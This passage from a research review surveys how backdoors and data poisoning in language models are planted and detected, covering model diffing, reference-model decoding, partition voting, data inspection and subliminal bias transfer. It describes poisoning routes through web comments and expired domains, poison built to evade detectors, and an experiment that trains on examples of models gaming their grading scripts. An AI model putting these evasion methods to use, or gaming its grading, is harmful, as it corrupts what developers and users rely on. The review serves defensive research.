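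Haselhorst and colleagues avoid the need for triggered prompts by fine-tuning a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the imitation copies the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and look for the groups where the activations differ most.

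In a public model trained to respond to a fixed trigger string with a hostile sentence, prompts containing the trigger scored about 11 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts close to the trigger scored about 4 above, so an auditor might be able to follow high scores towards it. The signal was weaker for a backdoor that required two conditions at once, where the corresponding scores were 4.8 and 3.0.

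The auditor's prompts must still come near the trigger. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A large collection is likely to contain prompts close to a backdoor about a popular series of novels, one of their examples, but less likely to contain any close to a trigger such as a particular company's name in a file path.

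### What the theory rules out

Some backdoors are provably impossible to find, but an attacker can't plant them just by adding text to the web. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to build such backdoors, both for classifiers.

The first uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a component to a finished model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If so, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it answers as before. A tester who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one. An auditor with the weights might notice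 the extra component, but still couldn't produce a trigger.

The second construction also defeats auditors who have the weights. It applies to a simple type of model in which the first layer is random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after. The attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret direction hidden in it, then trains the model honestly on clean data. Under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, no efficient test can tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, even given the complete model and its training data. The attacker can use the secret direction to change the model's answer to any input by adjusting that input slightly.

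In both cases the attacker builds the model. Someone who plants web pages can't add a component or choose the initial weights, so they must rely on ordinary training to form the backdoor. Nothing suggests that a language model could learn to verify digital signatures from examples in its pretraining text. The theorem better fits a dishonest employee or a supplier of finished models, who could also train a model to evade a known detector. But the proof for auditors who have the weights covers a much simpler kind of model than a language model.

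Auditors who can only send queries may be unable to find a trigger even when it uses no cryptography. Bouaziz and colleagues planted a secret prompt of 256 random tokens through training text alone, and no outsider could guess it. It is less clear whether auditors with access to the weights could find a trigger. The memorized triggers and unusual activations in fine-tuned models suggest that ordinary training leaves traces, but no theorem guarantees that it always does, or that an auditor could find those traces at the poisoning rates used in pretraining.

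## Can comparing models trained on different data reveal the poison?

Comparing two models can reveal poison if only one of them learned from it and the auditor tries a prompt that triggers it. The other model provides a normal answer for comparison, so the auditor doesn't have to judge the suspect model's answer on its own. This works fairly well for models poisoned in fine-tuning, because the model from before fine-tuning is often public. A model poisoned in pretraining has no clean earlier version. An auditor could train substitutes on separate slices of the data, but apparently no one has tested that method for finding poison.

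### A fine-tuned model and its base

Localize-and-Detect, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for poison that acts on one type of task, such as writing short verse. When a poisoned model does that task, it adds content the attacker chose, such as the name of a country. The auditor only has to query the fine-tuned model and the base model it was fine-tuned from.

The researchers poisoned 216 models during fine-tuning, half of them built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and half on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each model on 1,000 harmless examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples. The poison targeted short verse, long narratives or turns of dialogue.

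The audit's first stage, Stage A, searches for the affected task. The auditor has a list of 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and both models then read the same text. At every position, the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D* = ½ × KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ × KL(*q*, *m*), where *m* = (*p* + *q*) ÷ 2

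Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities from the fine-tuned model and the base, and KL(*p*, *m*) is the sum of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *m*) over all tokens. *D* is 0 if the two models' probabilities are identical and at most log 2, or about 0.69. If the base gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10% and the fine-tuned model gives them 50% each, *D* is about 0.10. A task's score is the average of *D* over all its prompts and positions, and the three highest-scoring tasks go on to Stage B.

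In Stage B, the auditor collects up to 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks. A program then looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and include at least one word found in neither the prompt nor any of the base model's answers. If one string appears in at least 60% of the answers, the audit reports poisoning and names the task.

| Poisoned models | Number | Target task in Stage A's top three | Caught by Stage B when given the right task |
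| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 10 poisoned examples (1.0%) | 36 | 18 | 15 |
| Llama, 30 poisoned examples (2.9%) | 36 | 25 | 24 |
| Llama, 50 poisoned examples (4.8%) | 36 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, all three doses | 108 | 81 | 68 |

With both stages combined, the audit identified the target task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, or 54% overall. The figure is low partly because many of the attacks barely worked. Only 102 of the 216 models included the planted content in at least 60% of their answers on the target task. Of the 53 Llama models that did, the audit identified the target task for 45.

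Sun and colleagues used 60% both as the detection threshold and as the cutoff for a successful attack, which partly explains why detection matched attack success so closely. An attack that works 40% of the time could still do a lot of harm, and this audit would usually miss it.

The audit falsely flagged only one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in its summaries of dialogue. Both the shortlist and the comparison with the base model kept false alarms down. Without the comparison, Stage B would have caught 107 of the 108 Llama models but raised an alarm in 96 of 430 tests on clean ones. When the researchers skipped the shortlist and ran Stage B on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

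### Where the audit fails

The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the target task from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found some or all of the planted content, because the poison had spread to other tasks.

Varied fine-tuning data also makes the poison harder to find. The researchers retrained 12 of the poisoned models with harmless examples from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20. The audit then identified the right task for at most two of them, compared with eight before, because harmless training had changed many other tasks just as much. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to eight but required 3.3 times as many answers. Commercial fine-tuning data usually covers far more than 20 tasks, so this is probably the most serious practical limit.

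The audit's results also depend on the wording of its prompts. When the auditor's prompts for the target task used the same instructions as the poisoned examples, the audit found 55 Llama models. With paraphrased instructions, it found 34 in the same run. Part of this drop occurred because the attacks themselves were weaker, with a median success rate of 47% instead of 59%.

Sun and colleagues also tested poison written to get past Stage B. All 12 models poisoned this way produced the planted content less often than the originals, and the audit caught the only two whose attacks still succeeded. However, an earlier attack of this kind had escaped Stage B and still succeeded.

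Access to the weights did not improve the search for the target task. Stage A put it in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, whereas comparing the models' hidden states (the activations passed from layer to layer) with those of the base model did so for only 25. Comparing them instead with the hidden states of clean models fine-tuned on the same task put the target task in the top three every time. But in three test pairs, a similar signal also ranked that task first for the clean model, so the comparison was detecting training on the task, whether or not the training data was poisoned.

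### Reading the difference itself

Model diffing examines what changed inside a model during fine-tuning, usually without testing it on particular tasks. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several diffing methods on backdoors they had fine-tuned into Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Each method measures a difference between the suspect model and its base, then converts it into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

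The methods differ in what they compare:

- Output comparison finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most often on 1,000 ordinary texts.
- Activation comparison averages the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts.
- Weight comparison subtracts one set of weights from the other and finds the directions that changed most. It needs no text, apart from whatever a decoder needs to translate directions into tokens.

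Comparing models' outputs or activations can reveal poisoning without the trigger because fine-tuning on a narrow behaviour often slightly changes how a model processes unrelated text. A model that learned to mention whales after a trigger may also give "whale" a slightly higher probability in a news article, but the increase is far too small for a benchmark to show.

Output comparison worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors. The researchers then retrained each backdoor with a penalty for leaving this kind of trace. Output and activation comparison mostly failed on these versions, but weight comparison was largely unaffected. With the best decoder, it put a word describing the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Other changes to the training or weights could hide a backdoor from weight comparison but not from the other two methods, so no single method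 resisted both kinds of evasion. Both require control of the training or the finished weights, which an attacker who only plants web pages doesn't have.

These rankings make the methods look more useful than they would be in practice, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to spot "whale" among many unrelated tokens and realise that it matters. The doses were also high. In one case, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

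The study's most important contribution may be its control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger often ranked it first or second in the backdoored models, and just as high in the controls. Like Sun and colleagues' internal signals, the method detected what the model had trained on, so an auditor would still have to test whether a candidate trigger changes the model's answers.

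### A second model that checks each word

Comparison can also protect users directly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second, reference model alongside the suspect one. For each token the suspect model writes, they calculate a suspicion score:

*s* = probability from the suspect model ÷ probability from the reference model

If *s* is 20 or more, the researchers discard the token and let the reference model choose a replacement. They tested five attacks planted during fine-tuning in models with 7 billion parameters. Attack success rates fell from 20–77% to at most 3%. The models' scores on MT-bench, a test of helpfulness, hardly changed, and generation took 1.3 times as long on average.

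The formula limits which poison this defence can stop. A probability can't exceed 100%, so *s* can reach 20 only if the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Gibberish, an attacker's web address or an unexpected brand name would often be that unlikely. But if poison raises the probability of a false medical claim from 20% to 60%, the score is only 3 and the claim goes through. *CROW* (2024) tested the same defence and found that it worked well in general but left attack success as high as 67% when the planted behaviour was a refusal. This may be because a refusal consists of common words, each fairly likely after the one before it.

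The reference model doesn't have to be perfectly clean. When Li and colleagues used reference models that other attackers had backdoored, attack success stayed at or below 5%, because the two models had learned different planted behaviours. The defence fails if both models learned the same one, which is a real danger when the poison is in web text.

### No clean base for pretraining poison

All of these comparisons rely on a reference model that never saw the poison. If the poison entered in pretraining, the base model has it too. Comparing the finished assistant with its base then roughly cancels it out:

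(poisoned pretraining + clean post-training) − poisoned pretraining = clean post-training

The auditor would see the effects of learning to chat, follow instructions and refuse, but little or nothing of the planted behaviour. The result would look like a clean assistant's.

Comparing a model with another company's model may not reveal the poison, because developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same public web. A false claim on thousands of pages could reach both models, which would then give the same false answer. If only one model learned the claim, the auditor would have to find it among all the other differences that come from the models' data, designs and post-training.

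The imitation method of Haselhorst and colleagues reduces these ordinary differences, and it doesn't need the suspect model's exact base model. In two of their tests, the public model came from the same family as the suspect model but was not its ancestor, and prompts with the trigger still stood out strongly. When they trained a backdoor to evade this comparison, it responded to only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have set it off, although they tried this on only one backdoor.

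They also applied the method to two Chinese models that no one had deliberately poisoned, looking for censorship of politically sensitive subjects. Prompts on those subjects scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.85 for DeepSeek-7B. The researchers note that such a difference can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour on purpose. The method also needs a clean public model for comparison, so it would miss poison that both the tested model and the clean one picked up from the web. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

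A developer can compare its final model with checkpoints saved during pretraining, which requires no extra training. If 1,000 planted documents are spread evenly through the training data, a checkpoint saved after a tenth of pretraining has been trained on about 100 of them. But it has also learned much less about everything else, so most of its differences from the final model would come from ordinary learning.

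### Splitting the data into slices

An auditor who has the pretraining data could split it into slices and train a separate model on each, instead of looking for a clean model. The result depends largely on how the auditor splits the data. Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 documents and the auditor makes ten slices.

If the auditor assigns documents to the ten slices at random, each slice gets about 100 of the 1,000 planted documents, usually between 80 and 120. That may be too few for any slice model to learn the behaviour, since Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 documents but not with 100. In that case, no slice model would stand out from the others, but the full model, trained on all 1,000, would misbehave where they did not. The auditor could use the slice models as a rough clean reference.

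With 5,000 planted documents, each of the ten slices of training data would contain about 500. All ten models would probably learn the backdoor and agree with each other and with the full model, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Random splitting may not help with planted falsehoods at all. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 false articles about a vaccine and 4,000 true ones. If it is split randomly into ten slices, each gets about 100 false and 400 true articles, the same proportions as before. If a model's belief depends on the proportion of false articles rather than their number, a model trained on any slice will be misled about as much as one trained on the full corpus. No one seems to have measured whether the proportion or the number matters more.

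Splitting the data by source instead, for example with news sites in one slice and discussion forums in another, can isolate the poison. If the attacker posted all 1,000 documents on one forum, they all end up in one of the ten slices, where they make up ten times as large a share as they did of the whole collection. Only the model trained on that slice should then misbehave.

The auditor could also leave out one slice at a time and train on the other nine-tenths of the data. This is called source ablation when the slices are sources. The table compares the four plans for the same 1,000 documents. The cost column assumes that every model is as large as the original and cost is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

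| Training data for each of the ten models | Planted documents each model sees | Likely result when the auditor tries the trigger | Cost in full pretraining runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random slice | About 100 | No model misbehaves | 1 |
| One source | 1,000 for one model, none for nine | One model misbehaves | 1 |
| Everything except a random slice | About 900 | All ten misbehave | 9 |
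| Everything except one source | None for one model, 1,000 for nine | One model behaves normally | 9 |

All four plans reveal the poison only if the auditor tries the trigger or raises the topic. Slices give the auditor something to compare an answer with, but they don't show which question to ask.

Asking many questions and looking for disagreement could work for topic-bound poison, but single disagreements mean little. If each of ten clean models gave an odd answer to a random 5% of questions, the chance that exactly one model would be the odd one out on a given question is

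10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 32%

In a test of 10,000 questions, about 3,200 would have exactly one model disagreeing with the rest. A useful warning would be one model disagreeing with the others on most questions about a single drug. Even then, the cause may be innocent, since a model trained on medical papers should correctly answer some drug questions that the forum model gets wrong.

Splitting by source also assumes that the poison is concentrated in one place. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes attackers planting text across the web as third-party content on sites they don't run. If planted text comes from thousands of unrelated sites, a split by source could scatter it almost as evenly as a random split would.

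### Letting the slices vote

Slice models can also protect against poison by voting on each answer, with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed one such method, *Deep Partition Aggregation*, for classifiers. A fixed function called a hash assigns each training example to a slice based only on the example's content, so adding or removing one example changes only one slice. A separate classifier trains on each slice, and the most common answer wins.

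To find the guarantee, assume the worst, namely that a single planted example gives the attacker complete control of its slice's vote. The attacker's best move is to switch a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the answer can't change unless the attacker adds or removes more than

(*n*₁ − *n*₂) ÷ 2

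examples, rounded down. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2. Two planted examples can make it 6 to 4 at worst, so the answer stands. Three can make it 5 to 5. The answer then survives only if the tie-breaking rule favours it, so the exact formula subtracts one from the gap if the rule favours the runner-up.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers triggered backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. Even when the trigger is present, the attacker controls only the votes of models trained on poisoned slices.

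More slices allow a larger gap, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten categories. The last column gives the number of images an attacker could add or remove while the vote still provably gave the right answer for half of the test images.

| Images | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images withstand |
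| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since accuracy is below 50% |

Models can learn digits from a few dozen examples, so voting works very well on them. On the photographs, voting lowers accuracy a lot and provides little protection, but it may still be hard to improve on. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, voting over slices comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible.

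The guarantee is hard to apply to pretraining. Guaranteeing protection against 1,000 planted documents requires at least 2,000 slices, even if all the models agree. Split that way, a trillion-token collection would leave 500 million tokens per slice, enough for a model with only 25 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. However, the guarantee assumes that one planted document can control a model's vote, which is very pessimistic because a simple backdoor takes about 250. In practice, ten models trained on random slices with 100 planted documents each might easily outvote the attacker, though this would not be proven. If the hash used only the website's address, the guarantee would be measured in compromised websites instead of documents, which would help against an attacker with a few sites.

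### Why free text is harder to vote on

A classifier chooses from a fixed set of answers, so models that agree will usually vote for the same one. Good written answers to the same question can differ from the first words, such as "You should" and "To clean". A hundred models might write a hundred different correct paragraphs, so votes on whole answers would be too scattered to produce a clear winner.

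Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on one token at a time. Every model then continues from the winning token, so they all complete the same text. The guarantee for a passage is only as strong as its closest vote. Plain voting among 20 models based on OLMo-1B, each post-trained on a slice of preference data, guaranteed on average the first 6.1 tokens of an answer against one changed example and half a token against nine.

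The researchers therefore also use a weaker guarantee that often matters more, which rules out a particular harmful phrase but allows harmless changes in wording. An attacker usually needs to change more votes to make a specific token win than to stop the expected one from winning. On the same models, this guarantee covered 20.8 tokens against one changed example and 9.2 tokens against nine changed examples.

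Voting worked best for choosing software tools, which is close to classification. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 slices and fine-tuned a small model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the winning tool. The winning tool was correct 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But a single graphics processor running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

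Voting also reduced real attacks by more than the guarantees require. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the success rate of the most effective attack fell from 48.9% on a single model to 5.7% with 20 models voting. However, all the voting models in these experiments started from the same pretrained model and differed only in post-training. Poison in the pretraining data would reach all of them and could make them all vote for the poisoned output.

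### The cost of pretraining slices

Protecting against pretraining poison would require separate pretraining runs. Training ten models of the original size, each on a tenth of the data, would take about as much compute as the original run, but each model would have far too little data for its size. Making each model a tenth of the size would restore the original ratio of data to parameters and cut the total compute to a tenth of the original run's. With a trillion tokens, that would mean training ten models of about 5 billion parameters instead of one of 50 billion.

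However, smaller models may not show the poison. Hu and colleagues' attack worked far less often on their smallest agents than on their largest, so a backdoor that is dangerous in the full model could be nearly absent from a slice model trained on every planted document. The auditor would also have to post-train each slice model, because some planted behaviours appear only once a model can follow instructions or issue commands.

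Source ablation with full-sized models avoids most of this problem because each model is trained on nine-tenths of the data, but training ten of them takes as much compute as nine full runs. That might be reasonable once an auditor knows the trigger and wants to find out which source the poison came from, but it would be a lot of compute to use on searching for an unknown trigger.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove a data source from a model without further training. The model has a separate module for each data collection, such as news, code or Reddit posts. The owner of each collection trains its module alongside a frozen public model, and anyone running the combined model can switch a module off. An auditor who had found a planted behaviour could switch the modules off one by one and see when the behaviour stopped.

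Shi and colleagues designed this for data owners who want to withdraw their data, and evaluated it on 31 ordinary tasks rather than on poison. Poison from the web would most likely end up in the public model, which is trained mostly on web text. That model is also the hardest part to remove, because every other module depends on it.

### Models that could provide a test

No published experiment appears to have used models trained on separate pretraining slices to look for poison. The studies that apply slicing and voting to language models split post-training data, and those that compare a model with its base model examine fine-tuning. However, researchers have released models that would be a good starting point for such an experiment.

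Godey and colleagues report that the triggers they planted in the Gaperon models switch the language about 90% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, so an audit would have a real effect to detect. Splitting the training data into ten random slices would put about 2,560 of the 25,600 planted samples per trigger in each slice, probably enough for every model trained on a slice to learn the switch. With 100 slices, each would get about 256, close to the number that was just enough for the gibberish backdoor.

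*Apertus* (2025) describes another open model family with a much smaller dose. Its developers put 50 harmless conversations in the pretraining data, each twice, and published them so others can check for their effects. One hundred documents may be too few to change the finished model, and splitting the data into ten random slices would leave only about ten in each. A slice experiment on either family would need new pretraining runs, including one on the data without the planted text to show how much models differ without it.

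## Can inspecting the training data reveal the poison?

Inspecting the training data can reveal poison that looks suspicious on its own and makes up a few per cent of a dataset. It is much less reliable at the smaller shares typical of pretraining, and some poison looks harmless in every document. An auditor who has the data therefore still has to test the model. Having the data does help, because the planted text must be in it and the auditor can look for it without guessing a trigger or a topic.

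### How planted text gets into a corpus

Most attackers can't write to a company's training files, so they have to get their text in through the web. Early research concentrated on sources developers were known to use. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two in 2024. The first was datasets published as lists of web addresses instead of files. Anyone who buys an expired domain on such a list controls what later downloaders receive from it. The other was Wikipedia, where a false edit enters the corpus if it is still on the page when someone copies the site. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public pretraining collection, and nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl.

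For *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Victoria Graf and colleagues studied a route into that much larger part, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that text posted on a web page ends up in a training corpus:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

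3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first figure is the share of 181,857 sampled Common Crawl pages on which they detected comments. For the other two, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of the pages, not on the live sites, and ran the copies through the public tools used to build Dolma 3. Rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left.

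At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The 0.13% estimate is rough. In a separate count, only 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and counting only those pages would lower it to about 0.03%, but an attacker could also skip pages that have no comment section. It is also unclear whether 250 comments would be enough, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the 250 documents that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens.

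In the same analysis, the researchers ruled out online advertisements as another route for poisoned text. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the saved pages.

The filters removed most of the planted comments, but apparently by accident. They evaluate whole pages and discard most of them for reasons unrelated to poison. Pages with their natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference the researchers do not consider significant.

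### One hundred random documents

An auditor could instead have a language model read the data and flag anything worrying. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the fine-tuning data for their politician-loyal models. They drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. At a poisoning rate of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations that got the top rating were planted. At 6.25%, three of the five were planted, and at 3.125%, one of the three was.

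Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is fair at these rates. In pretraining, though, a sample of 100 documents would probably contain no poison. The table treats planted documents as typical in length, so their share of tokens equals their share of documents.

| Poisoning rate | Planted documents expected in 100 | Chance of at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance of one |
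| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% (fine-tuning) | 12.5 | Almost 100% | 23 |
| 3.125% (fine-tuning) | 3.1 | 96% | 95 |
| 0.1% (Zhang and colleagues' usual rate) | 0.1 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% (vaccine misinformation) | 0.001 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 0.00016% (Souly and colleagues' largest model) | 0.00016 | 0.016% | 1.9 million |

A developer could afford to have a model read 3,000 documents, or even 1.9 million, but false alarms would be a problem. Across the three samples, the monitor gave its top rating to nine of the roughly 22 planted conversations, or about 41%, and to six of the roughly 278 harmless ones, or about 2%. At these rates, if 100 of 100,000 documents were planted (0.1%), the monitor would flag about 41 of them along with some 2,200 harmless documents, so about one flag in 50 would be correct.

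These rates come from 15 flagged conversations, so they are very uncertain. Web text may produce more or fewer false alarms than chats. The 41% probably understates the monitor's ability, because many of the planted conversations show the model refusing to help an extremist and contain nothing that should worry a reader.

### Why a filter has to catch nearly everything

False alarms matter less if the developer simply deletes whatever the monitor flags. Pipelines like Dolma 3's already throw away most of the pages they receive, so losing another 2% of harmless text would cost little. A filter's problem is the poison it misses. Going by Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the developer needs to leave fewer than 250 planted documents, and preferably no more than 100, the dose that failed. If *N* planted documents reach the filter and *k* may remain,

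recall needed = 1 − *k* ÷ *N*

| Planted documents reaching the filter | Recall that leaves 250 | Recall that leaves 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Alber and colleagues produced 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100, so the last row is plausible. A filter with the monitor's 41% recall would miss 29,500 of them. Behaviours that are harder to implant, such as Hu and colleagues' malicious command, need more poison, so a filter can miss more of it and still prevent the attack. But a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviour an attacker has chosen.

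Filters can realistically catch most strange-looking poison. Many developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, and Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this. Gibberish answers survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger string attached to harmful requests survived in 6.7%. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%, because they are fluent sentences and rephrasing is meant to preserve meaning. Fluent poison is also hard to filter. A false statement about a drug or a note about a software change has the same vocabulary and grammar as the true text around it, so a filter that can't check the facts has little basis for flagging it.

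Poison that looks like ordinary text may be weaker in some cases. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing planted brand comparisons, some written as labelled chats and some as unlabelled text. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, both kinds made the largest model favour the attacker's brand 18 to 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean post-training, the effect fell to 2.6 points for the labelled chats and vanished for the unlabelled text. But in Hu and colleagues' agents, prose worked better than imitation chats, so a developer can't assume that poison that reads like normal prose is harmless.

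A document's origin may reveal poisoning even when its content does not. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, being more suspicious of pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of the same page from different crawls to find new user-written text. These checks don't depend on recognising a false claim, but Graf and colleagues did not test them, and the checks would not help against an attacker who owns the site.

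### A bias that no single answer shows

Reading documents one at a time can't reveal some kinds of poison, even to a reader who knows what the attacker did. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to feel warmly towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday instructions. They then deleted every answer that a word list or a language-model judge flagged as related to the target. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. One in the pro-UK set defines an API (an interface between programs) as "A software intermediary."

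Models fine-tuned on these answers still acquired the preference, even when the teacher came from a different company. The researchers asked each model 50 questions about its favourite things in the target's category. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on a Gemma-3 teacher's answers, under three treatments of the data.

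| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Filtered by a judge told how the attack worked | Every answer paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge in the middle column was given the target, the method and the model that wrote the answers, yet it flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of them. A simpler judge and a word-frequency filter caught every example of an ordinary triggered backdoor, but they flagged these answers at about the same rate as clean data. Paraphrasing weakened the preference, though it usually did not remove it.

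Here, testing the model worked better than inspecting the data. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the pro-Reagan model directly, a judge noticed something odd in 100% of the tests, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on a version that showed its preference only when a trigger was present.

The attack works only when a large share of the training data is poisoned. In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher, and in the triggered version half did. The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The experiments are therefore most relevant to companies that fine-tune one model on another's answers, and give little reason to expect the same effect from poisoning 0.1% of a web corpus.

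### Looking at the whole dataset at once

A bias spread thinly over thousands of answers can still show up in their average. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for a clean model's answer to the same prompt, averaged the differences over the dataset, and looked up the 20 words in a large vocabulary closest to that average.

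When the clean answers came from an unbiased copy of the teacher, the 20 words included one related to the planted topic for 97% of the datasets, and one related to a given wrong topic 7% of the time. When the teacher was unknown and the clean answers came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The words usually pointed more to a general area, such as religion, than to a specific topic, such as Catholicism. The words also can't show whether the data is for or against the topic.

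Suppose the bias moves each answer towards the topic by 0.02 standard deviations, far too little to notice in one answer. The average of *n* answers has a standard error of 1 ÷ √*n* standard deviations, or about 0.0045 for 50,000 answers, so the shift is about 4.5 standard errors and easy to detect. If only one answer in 1,000 were poisoned, the average shift would be 1,000 times smaller, and detecting it as clearly would take a million times as many answers, or 50 billion. Averaging therefore suits a dataset that is mostly poisoned, as all of Jürß and Liò's were. For a web corpus, an auditor would have to average over one source at a time and hope that the poison is concentrated in a few sources.

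Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), present another method, GradDiff, which also identified the trait planted by Phantom Transfer. It is unsupervised, so the auditor doesn't have to supply examples of the trait. They developed it on poisoned datasets and their clean counterparts, but an auditor of web text has no clean counterpart. They see the same problem without an attacker when developers train a model on another model's answers. Unwanted traits such as political censorship can carry over even after the developers filter out documents that obviously show them.

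### Harmless alone, harmful in company

The effect of a document can also depend on the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists of numbers taught a model to answer in German only after the researchers added clean lists. They found the same pattern with text that contains no falsehoods. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 requests to name a bird. Each request began with the same user's name, and each answer was a real but obsolete American bird name from an 1838 book. When that user's name appeared in unrelated questions, the model wrote as if it lived in the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers. The rate rose to 71.9% after the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names that are still in use.

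An auditor who noticed the old bird names might sensibly train a test model on them alone, find that it mostly seemed normal, and clear the data. Clarke and colleagues showed that the same mistake is possible with more worrying data. They used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, each with an instruction that passing the grading script was its only goal. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the same instruction, hardly more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% of the training examples were of this kind, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

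The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to work well. General instruction data alone had no effect in the experiments with number lists and birds, and a small effect in the grading experiment. A web corpus contains ordinary text of almost every kind, so it might well include clean text that resembles the poison, but Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining. One of their results suggests a limit, since more clean data weakened the backdoor again when the poison became so rare that a training batch (the group of examples processed in one step) held less than one poisoned example on average. At a poisoning rate of 0.00016%, a batch would need about 625,000 documents to contain one poisoned document on average.

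### Searching with a lead

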